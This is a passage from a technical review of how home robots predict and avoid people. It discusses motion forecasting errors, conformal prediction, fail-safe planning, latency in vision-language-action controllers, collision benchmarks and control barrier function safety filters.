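| Whole body, two sets of recordings | About 0.6 s | 10.7 and 14.6 cm | Yang and colleagues |
| Whole body, two sets of recordings | 1 s | 19.4 and 21.5 cm | Yang and colleagues |
| Path through the room | 2 s | 25 cm | Nilavadi and colleagues |
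| Joints during assembly work | Average over 2 s | 7 to 11 cm | Falqueto and colleagues |
| Path of pedestrians | 4.8 s | 51 cm | Al-Tawil and colleagues |

These forecasts were tested in fairly easy conditions. Nilavadi and colleagues point out that their indoor recordings mostly show people who stay in one place to sit, eat or talk. The 51 cm figure comes from clean records of where pedestrians walked, whereas a robot has to forecast from noisy camera data. The forecast by Al-Tawil and colleagues rounded off pedestrians' sharp turns, so its error was large just when a person did something unexpected.

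Forecasting also takes time. Yang and colleagues' network needs 0.25 seconds per forecast on older graphics cards. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 cm in that time, about twice the forecast's average error. Yang and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the forecast reaches one second ahead. Nilavadi and colleagues' method needs only 0.017 seconds, so the delay isn't a fundamental problem.

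### Do learned forecasts beat a straight line?

Neural networks usually predict better than a constant-velocity forecast on the kind of scene they trained for. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of eight networks on the same pedestrian recordings. Six beat constant velocity, and the best reduced the error after 4.8 seconds from 1.15 metres to 0.32. However, the scoring favours the networks, because each makes 20 guesses and only the closest counts. A robot can't know in advance which guess that will be. Al-Tawil and colleagues describe their 51 cm as the error of a single forecast, which would be more impressive. But the score they list for one rival network is identical to its best-of-20 score in *TrajEvo*, so they may be comparing a single forecast with the best of 20.

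Networks do less well in unfamiliar places. Zhao and colleagues tested three on recordings that none had trained on. Two still beat plain constant velocity, but the third had an average error about 2.5 times as large. The best results came from short programs that a language model wrote and improved by trial and error. One program's main rule is a refined version of constant velocity.

Every home is unfamiliar to a new robot, and homes differ from pavements. According to *THUD++* (2024), people's movement is hard to forecast indoors because narrow rooms contain many obstacles and people stop to talk or stand in each other's way. Better training data should help. *LocoVR* (2024) recorded pairs of people walking through 131 virtual homes, and networks trained on these recordings forecast real indoor movement better than those trained on earlier indoor data.

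A robot that can stop in half a second gains little from learned forecasts, because people don't get far in that time. In a comparison by Thumm and colleagues, assuming that a person's pose would not change gave an average error of 8.8 cm after 0.4 seconds, and the best network gave 5.7 cm. That 3 cm gain is small next to the 20 cm allowed in the earlier examples for position errors and outstretched hands. *KOALA* (2026), which tracks people through their effect on Wi-Fi signals, found a similar gain of 2.6 cm after one second. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Context-Aware Human Trajectory Prediction* (2022) reports that assuming constant velocity worked about as well as its own method at the shortest horizon and clearly worse at longer ones. Learned forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing a route across the room than for deciding when to brake.

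### Every place a person could reach

A reachable set is the region that contains every position a person could get to in a given time. If the person can move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, it is a circle with this radius:

radius = 1.6 × time

After half a second the radius is 0.8 metres. After one second it is 1.6 metres, and the circle covers 8 square metres, nearly the whole floor of a 3-by-3-metre kitchen. After two seconds it covers 32 square metres, which is larger than most rooms.

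A forecast can give the robot a much smaller area to avoid. In the assembly study, the 95th-percentile error was 2.5 to 3 times the average error. If the same ratio holds for the whole-body forecasts in the table, a circle with a radius of roughly 0.6 metres would contain the person 95% of the time after one second. That circle covers 1.1 square metres, a seventh of the reachable set, so the robot could keep working in most of the kitchen, but the person would be outside the circle one time in twenty.

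The reachable set can fail too, if the assumed top speed is too low. A child running at 3 metres per second can be far outside the 1.6-metre circle after one second. Assuming 3 metres per second for everyone would be safer, but the circle would cover 28 square metres after one second, and the robot would rarely move fast with anyone in the room.

### Choosing the size of the region

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to decide how large the region around a forecast should be. For regions that contain the person 95% of the time, engineers would:

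1. Train the predictor on one set of recordings.
2. Run it on 999 other recorded movements and measure the error of each forecast.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 950th.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around every new forecast.

If a new movement comes from the same mix of people and situations as the 999, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 950th. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains that the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The method works with a poor predictor too, but the circles are then large.

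Thumm and colleagues used conformal prediction in their camera system, whose estimated failure rate was just within the limit for performance level d under favourable test conditions. They aimed for 99.99% coverage rather than 95%, and made each region larger when the network was less certain. The typical region was 7.6 times smaller in volume than one that assumes people can move at 2 metres per second in any direction. For a sphere, that means about half the radius, roughly 28 cm instead of 55. If forecasts halved the distance allowed for the person's movement, the robot in the earlier example would need a gap of about 1.2 metres instead of 1.6.

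When Thumm and colleagues used the network's own uncertainty estimate without calibration, the typical region shrank by another factor of eight, but the number of dangerous failures in their simulation rose from 4 to 24,722.

### Why 95% is too low

Suppose a robot makes 25 forecasts a second while someone is nearby. With 95% coverage, about 4,500 of its 90,000 forecasts an hour miss. Most misses are harmless because the robot isn't heading for the spot where the person ends up. But level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that fewer than one miss in 4.5 billion would lead to such a failure.

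Higher coverage requires much more data. The calculation needs at least 19 recorded movements for 95%, 9,999 for 99.99% and 999,999 for 99.9999%. With the minimum number, the radius is the largest error in the set, so one strange movement can make every region huge. The recordings also have to be independent, so a long video of one person adds little to the total.

A 95% average can also hide poor coverage of the people most at risk. If 95% of the recordings show adults and the regions contain them 97% of the time, overall coverage is still 95% even if the regions contain toddlers only 57% of the time:

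0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95

Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately for toddlers, provided they have enough recordings of toddlers near robots.

The guarantee no longer holds if people start to behave differently. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that the robot itself can cause this, because people respond when it becomes more cautious, and its old errors then no longer represent its new ones. In a home, a family might learn that the robot always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly and work out when this process converges.

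Another remedy is to adjust the regions continuously, enlarging them after misses and shrinking them after a run of successes. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this for robots in crowds, but its guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses. A robot could fail to predict a child's sudden turn on Monday, use overly large regions for the rest of the week and still meet its target. Engineers can also enlarge all regions in advance to allow for a limited change in behaviour, but they must know how large that change could be.

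A robot can also check whether what it sees resembles its training data. Thumm and colleagues check each camera picture and each sequence of poses this way. Their predictor needs 50 poses in a row, so randomly rejecting 5% of pictures would make 92% of forecasts unavailable. They fill the gaps with poses from earlier forecasts, but a valid new forecast was still available only about 75% of the time on recordings similar to the training data. The rest of the time, the robot has to use an old forecast or stop.

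### Moving only when a stop is available

A robot can plan safely without a forecast if it never makes a move that it couldn't follow with a safe stop. This is called fail-safe planning. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applied it to robot arms, and Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed it into a system called SARA shield. On their real arm, the following cycle ran 167 times a second:

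1. The system measures where each part of the person's body is and allows for measurement error and delay.
2. It plans the arm's next small step, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
3. It calculates all the space the arm would sweep through during the step and the stop, and all the space each body part could reach in the same time.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the system approved in the previous cycle.

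The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if the check has approved a stop to follow it. It therefore always has a safe stop available, as long as the person stays below the assumed top speed and the measurements are within their stated error. The planner can be as unreliable as a learned controller, because the check doesn't depend on how the planner chose the step.

SARA shield also permits contact if the arm would be moving slowly enough on contact to be harmless. It allows more energy when the person can move away than when the arm could trap them against a table or itself.

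To measure what this gains, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through its own pick-and-place work under different safety rules:

| Safety rule | Share of its motion the arm completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
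| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield: slow to a harmless speed when contact is possible | 92.6% |

A test with a person working next to the moving arm gave similar results, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the simpler fail-safe rule of stopping at the last safe moment. The arm therefore completed about 1.7 times as much motion with SARA shield. In separate collision tests, the force never exceeded the limits the researchers had set.

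None of these five rules forecasts where the person will go. Measuring people precisely and knowing exactly how the arm would brake raised the figure from 7% to 59%, and allowing harmless contact raised it to 93%. For this arm, a perfect forecast could have added at most the remaining 7 percentage points.

A home robot would probably gain less. The researchers used a motion-tracking system, which tracks people far more reliably than a robot's own cameras, and an arm fixed to a table stops much sooner than a tall robot on wheels. The energy limits also come from studies of adults. Under those limits, a point on the arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg can move at 0.87 metres per second if it might hit the chest, but only 0.23 if it might hit the face. A toddler's face is often the part of the body closest to the arm, so the arm would have to move at the lower speed more often.

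A humanoid robot can get into positions where any attempt to stop ends in a fall, and it has so many joints that calculating all of these positions exactly is impractical. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to recognize when a safe stop is still possible. This is a sensible approach, but if the network is sometimes wrong, it weakens the guarantee that the method depends on.

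### When no path is left

Cautious robots tend to get stuck. If a robot avoids everywhere that several people might go, those areas can merge until no permitted path remains, and the robot stands still or takes a long detour. Roboticists call this the freezing problem. It can happen with a single person at home. In a hallway one metre wide, a circle of the person's possible positions blocks the way as completely with a radius of 0.6 metres as with one of 1.6 metres.

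Better forecasts alone don't keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarizes earlier arguments that a robot could know everyone's exact path and still freeze, because it treats those paths as fixed. In a hallway one metre wide, a robot half a metre wide leaves half a metre free, about the width of an adult's shoulders. Two people would get past each other there because both would turn slightly and move towards the wall. A robot that expects the person to continue down the middle finds no gap, even though the person would make room as soon as the robot moved over.

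Researchers therefore usually forecast the movements of people and the robot together, assuming that people also make way. *Frozone* (2020) greatly reduced freezing by steering around areas where the robot was likely to get stuck, but its developers say they cannot eliminate it without human cooperation. In *L2B* (2020), the robot speaks to people to clear a path.

A robot that relies on people to cooperate can end up forcing them out of its way. In the *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) experiments, a version of the planner using constant-velocity forecasts made people run away from the robot or avoid it. Such a robot reaches its goal and may never hit anyone, but few families would want to live with it.

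In ordinary encounters, a robot may not need to assume that people will cooperate. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) compared controllers on a real robot that had to travel 8 to 10 metres past walking people in five scripted situations. The most reliable controller had trained with recorded pedestrians who never reacted to it. One trained with simulated people who did react was less reliable. However, each controller faced each situation only twice per test scene. A blocked hallway is also a harder case, because somebody has to give way.

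People and pets at home often won't move out of a robot's way. A toddler may run towards the robot because it is interesting, and speaking to the child could make this more likely. A sleeping dog stays where it is. An adult carrying a full laundry basket can't see what is in front of their feet, and someone reading a phone may not look up until the robot is very close. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) notes that even adults who are just talking can block a robot's way because they don't know what it is going to do.

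Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second meets a toddler walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second. When they are 1 metre apart, the robot predicts that the child will step aside and waits 0.3 seconds to see whether this happens. The child keeps walking, so the gap shrinks to 34 cm. If the robot takes another 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it hits the child.

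The robot can avoid this by using the assumption only to choose its route. It can move to one side of the hallway on the assumption that the person will take the other, while a fail-safe check approves only steps that would be safe even if the person walked straight into it. A toddler who doesn't make way then delays the robot but doesn't get hit. The robot can still get stuck when someone stays standing in a narrow hallway. It can then back out, ask them to move or, if its body is harmless at low speed, squeeze past.

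### What prediction adds

Prediction mostly makes a robot more productive, because a robot that can always stop safely can be safe without it, though slower. How much slower depends heavily on the robot's body. A light arm that was allowed to touch people lost only 7% of its motion, while an arm that had to stop for anyone within 1.17 metres lost 93%.

Forecasts also improve how a robot moves. In the comparison on the real robot, a planner that treated people as stationary obstacles often didn't start avoiding them until the robot was close. The controllers that used people's velocity slowed the robot or moved it aside earlier. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports smoother and safer movement with learned forecasts than with constant velocity. But more accurate forecasts don't reliably produce better navigation. In *SICNav-Diffusion*,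 the model that navigated best was not consistently the most accurate predictor.

Prediction adds more to safety when stopping is impossible or dangerous. With an extra second's warning, a humanoid in the middle of a step can put its foot down first, and a robot carrying hot oil can put down the pan. A robot that stands still can also be in the way of a running child, and an early forecast would let it move aside. Even a forecast that is sometimes wrong is useful in these cases, as long as the robot doesn't go faster because of it.

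Helping someone out of bed is harder still because the robot has to hold the person, so it can't follow a rule to stay out of their reach. It needs to predict how they will shift their weight, which depends on how it lifts them. For *HHI-Assist*, Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues (2025) recorded 908 clips, mostly of one person helping another to sit up or stand, and trained a network to forecast both people's movements one second ahead. The volunteers were healthy and between 21 and 50, so the recordings contain little of what makes the task dangerous, such as a frail person's knees giving way halfway up.

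## How do today's learned controllers behave when people and objects move?

A fail-safe planner like SARA shield works from explicit measurements of where people are. A VLA turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into motion, and its design doesn't require it to work out where anyone is. Whether it avoids a person depends on how soon a new image can change its motion and whether its training taught it to react to people.

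### How old is the picture the robot acts on?

Most current VLAs combine a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, with a smaller network that turns the result into movements. Each time the VLA runs, it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which output ten actions at a time, each lasting 0.05 seconds. The robot carried out five, then switched to a new chunk. Chunks keep the motion steady and give the network time to compute, but until a newer chunk arrives, the robot follows a plan based on an old image.

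The robot's reaction time depends on its inference time and its execution time. Inference time is the time between sending a picture and receiving new actions. Execution time is how long the robot spends on each chunk of actions before switching to the next.

In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous, the robot takes a picture, stands still while the network computes, carries out the actions and takes another picture. Suppose a child steps into view just after the robot has taken a picture. The robot finishes computing from the old picture, carries out those actions, takes a new picture and computes again:

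worst-case reaction time = 2 × inference time + execution time

An asynchronous robot computes the next chunk while it is still carrying out the current one. It takes a new picture once per execution time, without a pause in between:

worst-case reaction time = inference time + execution time

In the best case, the child appears just before the robot takes a picture, and either robot reacts after one inference time. The average reaction time is halfway between the best and worst cases.

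These formulas come from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, who also timed π0.5 on two graphics cards. On the cheaper one, an RTX 4060, the inference time was 0.30 seconds. Their robot carries out 30 actions a second, so it needs at least ten actions per chunk, or 0.33 seconds' worth, to avoid running out before the next chunk arrives. In the worst case, an asynchronous robot with this card reacts to a child as follows:

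- **0.00 s:** The robot takes a picture of an empty doorway and starts computing. A moment later, a child steps through.
- **0.30 s:** The new actions arrive. They are based on the picture without the child.
- **0.33 s:** The robot takes its next picture, which shows the child.
- **0.64 s:** The first actions based on that picture arrive, and the robot can start to brake.

At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 1.3 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared while a person walks towards it, as in the earlier example, it would need a gap of 3.5 metres, more than the width of a small kitchen. On the more powerful RTX 4090, the worst-case delay is only 0.18 seconds and the gap is 1.9 metres. These figures leave out the camera's delay and the motors' response time. They also assume that the VLA reacts correctly to the first picture that shows the child.

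A synchronous robot with the cheaper card could take up to 0.94 seconds to react, but it would stand still for 0.61 seconds of that time. It would move without taking account of the child for only 0.33 seconds, while the asynchronous robot would do so for the full 0.64 seconds it could take to react. Pauses that make a robot clumsy can therefore make it safer, at least if it is a light, slow arm, because a heavy robot rolling at 2 metres per second can't come to a complete stop several times a second.

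A home robot can also use a computer outside its body. Wen and colleagues put π0.5's inference time at 0.07 seconds on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots, and at 0.22 seconds on a powerful server reached over a slow internet connection.

### What a tenth of a second costs

To find out how much such delays matter, Wen and colleagues chose four tasks that VLAs almost always complete in simulation when nothing moves. They then moved the target around a loop at up to 0.2 metres per second and added delays of up to 0.25 seconds. They tested the VLAs π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, measuring each success rate over 200 attempts.

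When the target barely moved, a delay of 0.2 seconds changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. At a target speed of 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds cut π0.5's success rate at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. Most of the difference comes from the precision that placing requires, because the bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre.

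Dropping a package into a moving basket requires less precision, since the opening is 12 cm wide, but here the synchronous robot's pauses made the arm fall behind the basket. A 0.2-second delay slowed its approach by 34%. Computing while moving largely solved this problem for two of the three VLAs. At 0.1 metres per second, it raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%. GR00T improved only from 30% to 32%, but it struggled even without any delay. When the basket started in unfamiliar places and hardly moved, GR00T succeeded 52% of the time, compared with about 97% in the original layout.

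People move much faster than these targets. In a 0.1-second delay, the plate moves 1 cm, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 cm. The VLAs learned from demonstrations in which objects stayed still, and they approach a target at nearly the same speed however fast it moves. These tests measure how well a robot reaches a moving object rather than how well it avoids one, but the robot needs to know where the object is now to do either.

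### Quicker reactions and smoother motion

Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the wait for the first action. VLAs like π0.5 start each chunk of actions as random numbers and refine the whole chunk, typically in ten steps, before sending the robot any of it. The next action is easier to compute than one a second away because it depends closely on where the arm is now. FASTER finishes the next action in one step and sends it immediately, then refines the later actions while the arm moves.

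The table gives worst-case reaction times, calculated from Lu and colleagues' measurements, and the gap the robot in the earlier example would need. X-VLA is another VLA they tested.

| VLA and graphics card | Asynchronous | With FASTER | Gap needed, without and with FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 0.18 s | 0.16 s | 1.9 m and 1.8 m |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 0.64 s | 0.51 s | 3.5 m and 3.1 m |
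| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 0.25 s | 0.11 s | 2.1 m and 1.6 m |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 0.80 s | 0.33 s | 4.1 m and 2.4 m |

FASTER helps π0.5 less because π0.5 spends little time on refining. On the RTX 4090, skipping nine of the ten refining steps saves only 0.018 of 0.080 seconds. Most of the rest goes into processing the images and the instruction, which FASTER doesn't speed up. A better graphics card shortens π0.5's reaction time far more than FASTER does.

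Lu and colleagues also trained π0.5 to play table tennis with a real arm, using about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The synchronous version reacted too late to return the ball. Real-time chunking (RTC), which makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the previous one, made the swing smoother but did not start it any earlier. With FASTER, the arm started sooner and had time to turn the racket before the ball arrived.

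Smoothness can still matter more than reaction time for completing a task. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a real arm pick a red cube off a conveyor belt that was stationary or moving at 2.5 or 5 cm per second. When the arm carried out ten actions per chunk, the synchronous versions of π0.5 succeeded in 20% of attempts and the asynchronous ones in 60% to 75%. The best method was ABPolicy, which plans motion as smooth curves that join between chunks. RTC did as well as FASTER, even though RTC reacts more slowly. If a new chunk starts far from where the old one ended, the arm has to jump, which can hurt performance more than faster computing helps it.

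Stopping for a child is a different task from picking up a cube. A jerky transition is probably acceptable when a robot only has to brake, so reaction time should matter more than smoothness.

The settings that work best for a task can be bad for safety. One version of π0.5 that had trained for longer barely moved at the start of each chunk of actions, so when it updated its plan often, it never got past the slow start. It did best with 15 actions per chunk, which take 0.75 seconds at 20 actions a second. If a child appeared at the wrong moment, the robot would not react for 0.75 seconds plus the inference time.

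Li and colleagues also tried having the arm carry out fewer actions whenever the VLA's uncertainty was high. This never beat the best fixed number of actions, partly because a VLA's uncertainty about its plan can be low even when the object is about to move away. Each real-robot comparison had only 15 to 20 attempts per setting, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Remedy | Effect on worst-case reaction time | Other effects |
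|---|---|---|
| Faster computer | Shorter | More expensive, uses more power |
| Computing while moving | Shorter by one inference time | No pauses |
| Fewer actions per chunk | Shorter, until the computer can't keep up | More transitions; some VLAs stall |
| FASTER | Shorter | Actions may be slightly less accurate |
| More actions per second | Shorter | The robot moves faster |
| RTC and ABPolicy | Little or none | Smoother motion |
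| Training on how objects have been moving | None | Better on the conveyor belt, worse with a rolling can |

Carrying out more actions per second had the largest effect on the faster belt, where going from 20 to 30 raised ABPolicy's success from 13% to 93% because the arm finished each chunk of actions before the cube had moved far. But the arm also moves about 1.5 times as fast, so it would hit a person with about 2.25 times the energy.

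### Collisions in tests that count them

Learned controllers also hit things that don't move. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested how well six navigation controllers followed directions in simulated interiors, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. A run normally counts as a success if the robot stops within 3 metres of its goal, even if it hit something on the way. Depending on the controller, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included a collision with the surroundings. OmniNav reached its goal most often but also had the highest share of successful runs with collisions. On a second set of longer routes, another controller collided in 79.1% of its successful runs.

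The usual simulator settings hide this problem by letting the robot slide along whatever it hits. When Pham and colleagues changed the settings so that obstacles blocked the robot, OmniNav's success rate fell from 67.5% to 31.4%. The benchmark contains no people and doesn't measure force, so many of these contacts might be harmless. But a controller that brushes against walls it could have avoided would probably brush against people too.

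For arms, the most relevant test is *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark. In one group of tasks, the arm must do its job without touching a human hand holding an object in its way. The hand stays still in some tasks and moves in others, and a third set uses objects and hand positions not included in training. An attempt succeeds only if the arm finishes the job without breaking any safety rule.

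| VLA | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar objects and hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA | 0% | 20.7% | 0% |

Most failures happened without a collision. In the unfamiliar situations, π0.5 collided in 10% of attempts and failed without colliding in about 39%. Across the benchmark, the VLAs often hesitated until time ran out, moved the arm into a position it couldn't continue from, or reached for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner that was given the exact position of everything succeeded in 87% of attempts and never collided, so a safe path usually existed. The comparison doesn't show whether perception or planning caused the VLAs' failures, because the planner had an advantage in both.

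One collision in ten attempts would be far too many in a kitchen, where a robot that reached past the cook's hand ten times while they made dinner together would hit it about once. A real cook might pull the hand away, which the simulated hands don't do, but might also move it unexpectedly into the arm's path.

Two-armed robots also hit themselves. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) tested six VLAs on five two-handed tasks and found an average collision rate of 54% between the arms or between an arm and a held object. A learned risk estimator that blocks dangerous commands cut the rate to 23%. Joint sensors measure where both arms are, so these collisions probably happened because the VLAs used that information poorly, not because they failed to see an obstacle.

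### Never trained to avoid people, or unable to learn?

A controller may hit people because it can't learn to avoid them, or because its training never included people to avoid. If it learned from recordings of someone clearing a table with nobody else there, it has no examples of going around another person's hand. A collision then reflects that gap in the recordings, and is only weak evidence of what the same network could learn from better ones.

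Obstacle training can teach a VLA more than a fixed detour. Cui and colleagues trained the VLA π0.5 on demonstrations in which the arm went around obstacles. When they then removed the obstacles, the arm went straight to its target instead of repeating the detours.

There is also evidence that VLAs detect people and danger without acting on them. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited recordings of a robot on pavements, replacing pedestrians with objects such as bins and traffic cones in the same places. The paths planned by OmniVLA, a navigation VLA, didn't differ systematically between people and objects. OmniVLA made wider detours around whatever stood out more from the background, so someone in dark clothes against a dark wall might get less room than a bright traffic cone.

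The researchers then trained simple classifiers on OmniVLA's internal activity to predict whether a collision was approaching, and these were right about 74% of the time. Other classifiers could distinguish people from objects. The network therefore had some of the information it needed, but learning to copy recorded driving hadn't taught it to use that information.

The remedy, SALSA, trains the VLA further in two stages. In the first, the VLA trains on matched pictures of people and objects and learns to keep further away from people. In the second, a program labels each picture with the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle over the following second. The VLA learns to drive normally if that distance was over 30 cm, to slow down and steer away between 15 and 30 cm, and to stop below 15 cm. Stopping needed special attention because the original recordings contained almost no examples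 of it.

On 4,902 pictures from recordings not used in training, SALSA cut the number of planned paths that passed within 60 cm of an obstacle by 86%, from 2,460 to 334. The first stage alone slightly increased that number, so learning that people are special wasn't enough to keep the robot away from them. Even after both stages, the VLA left only 4.5 cm more room around people than around objects.

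Most of this evidence comes from recordings, where people can't react to what the robot would have done. Wang and colleagues also tested both versions on a real four-legged robot with a single colour camera. The original collided with a pedestrian in one of five encounters, and SALSA in none of five. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because five runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45%.

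*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine learned navigation controllers on simulated pavements where pedestrians respond to the robot, using 100 scenes for each kind of encounter. A run fails if the robot hits anything, leaves the pavement or takes more than a minute. OpenPilot, the best controller when no pedestrians were present, had trained on 1,000 hours of pavement driving.

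| Situation | Average success of nine controllers | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 38.5% | 81.8% |
| Pedestrian approaches from the front | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| Pedestrian approaches from the side | 19.8% | 34.8% |
| Pedestrian overtakes from behind | 43.2% | 95.2% |
| Pedestrians at a crossing | 3.8% | 0% |
| Pedestrian signals the robot to stop | 1.7% | 3.8% |

A person coming straight at the robot is among the hardest cases here and one of the most common in a home hallway. More general training evidently doesn't solve it, because OpenPilot had the most training and still did slightly worse than average.

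Training on the specific situation helps much more. Liu and colleagues used their simulator to generate examples of the two hardest situations and trained another controller, FlowPilot, on them. Its success rate at crossings rose from 13.6% to 69% in simulation and from 0% to 40% in a small real-world test. When a pedestrian signalled it to stop, its success rate rose from 0% to about 50% in both simulation and the real-world test. Many of the original failures therefore came from gaps in training. But a robot that ignores half of all signals to stop is still dangerous, and a robot in a home could face many more situations than these two.

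Learning to avoid people nearly every time is much harder. π0.5 collided with unfamiliar hands and objects in 10% of attempts after training on 500 collision-free demonstrations per training task, and in 12.7% after training on 50 per task. Each figure comes from about 150 attempts, so ten times as much data meant about four fewer collisions, a difference that could easily be chance.

More demonstrations of the same kind may be the wrong remedy. Cui and colleagues' examples all show safe movements, so the VLA never learns what happens when the arm gets too close. SALSA's labels contain that information, which may partly explain its much larger improvement. The experiments used different robots and tasks, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

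### What household success rates measure

Many of these tests use π0.5, a 2025 model. Physical Intelligence has since released newer models, and its results show how quickly robots are getting better at housework. In February 2026, its π0.6 model ran a Weave Robotics laundry robot at a cleaner's shop without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, the robot would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour day. Physical Intelligence says Weave folds laundry for customers in laundromats and homes, with remote specialists who intervene when necessary.

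Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer model, introduced in April, a single VLA that performs many tasks as well as models specialized for each. It can also combine skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although the company had collected no folding examples for that robot. Experienced human operators steering the same robot did about as well when they first tried the task.

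A robot's success can depend heavily on how people phrase the task. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* describes an early air fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) found a similar weakness in π0.5. On a real robot, π0.5 put named objects in a basket or on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts. It failed all 20 attempts when it had to work out which object the instruction meant, such as something a child sleeps with. The paper's own system, Pigey, succeeded every time.

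| Model | Task | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Move a named object | 95% | Real robot |
| π0.5 | Work out which object to move | 0% | Real robot |
| π0.5 | Complex household tasks | 13.5% | Simulation |
| π0.6 | Fold laundry | 92% of the time without help | Cleaner's shop |
| π0.7 | Fold T-shirts with an unfamiliar robot | 80% | Real robot |
| π0.7 | Use an air fryer | 5%, then 95% with better instructions | Real robot |

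The figure for complex tasks comes from *RoboLab* (2026), which also gives partial credit. π0.5 averaged 0.44 out of 1 on these tasks, so it often completed part of a task.

None of these results measures how often the robots collided with people or objects. In the simulated tasks, nothing moves except the robot and what it handles. The shop may have had staff and customers walking around, but the 92% would be the same whether or not the robot bumped into them, as long as it carried on folding. The same is true of the count of 778 garments that Sunday's robot folded in unfamiliar homes. Time per garment can show that a robot is useful, but not how close its arms came to anyone.

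A robot can also have a good safety record because its task rarely brings it near people. A laundry robot that stands in one place and moves its arms over a table puts few people at risk, so its record is weak evidence that a robot carrying clothes upstairs past a toddler would be safe.

Learned controllers are now reliable enough at some tasks with stationary objects to do paid work, provided a person can step in. They can often handle objects moving at a few centimetres per second if the computer is fast and the settings suit the task. They avoid people some of the time, and more often after being trained to. None of these studies measured how many times per hour a VLA-controlled robot touches people moving freely around a home, or how that rate changes with the robot's speed. Without such a measurement, nobody can say how fast one of these robots could safely move in a home if it relied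 on the VLA alone.

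## Can a separate safety layer keep a learned controller from hitting people?

A VLA that sometimes ignores people could still be safe enough to use if a safety filter reliably corrected it. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each command before the motors carry it out and changes it only as much as needed to prevent a collision. Like a fail-safe planner, it works no matter how the controller chose the motion. It can also run far more often than a VLA, so it can stop an arm that is still carrying out an action chunk based on an old picture.

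### The rule behind most filters

Most recent filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. In the simplest case, a robot moves in a straight line towards a person, and the quantity, h, is the gap beyond some minimum distance. If the minimum is 0.3 metres and the person is 0.8 metres away, h is 0.5 metres. The rule limits how fast h can shrink:

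rate at which h shrinks ≤ α × h

Engineers choose α, which sets how boldly the robot may approach. The gap shrinks at the combined speed of the robot and the person, so the rule caps the robot's speed:

robot's approach speed ≤ α × h − person's approach speed

With α = 2 per second and h = 0.5 metres, a person approaching at 0.5 metres per second leaves the robot 0.5 metres per second:

2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 metres per second

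If the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the result is negative, and the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second:

2 × 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.6 metres per second

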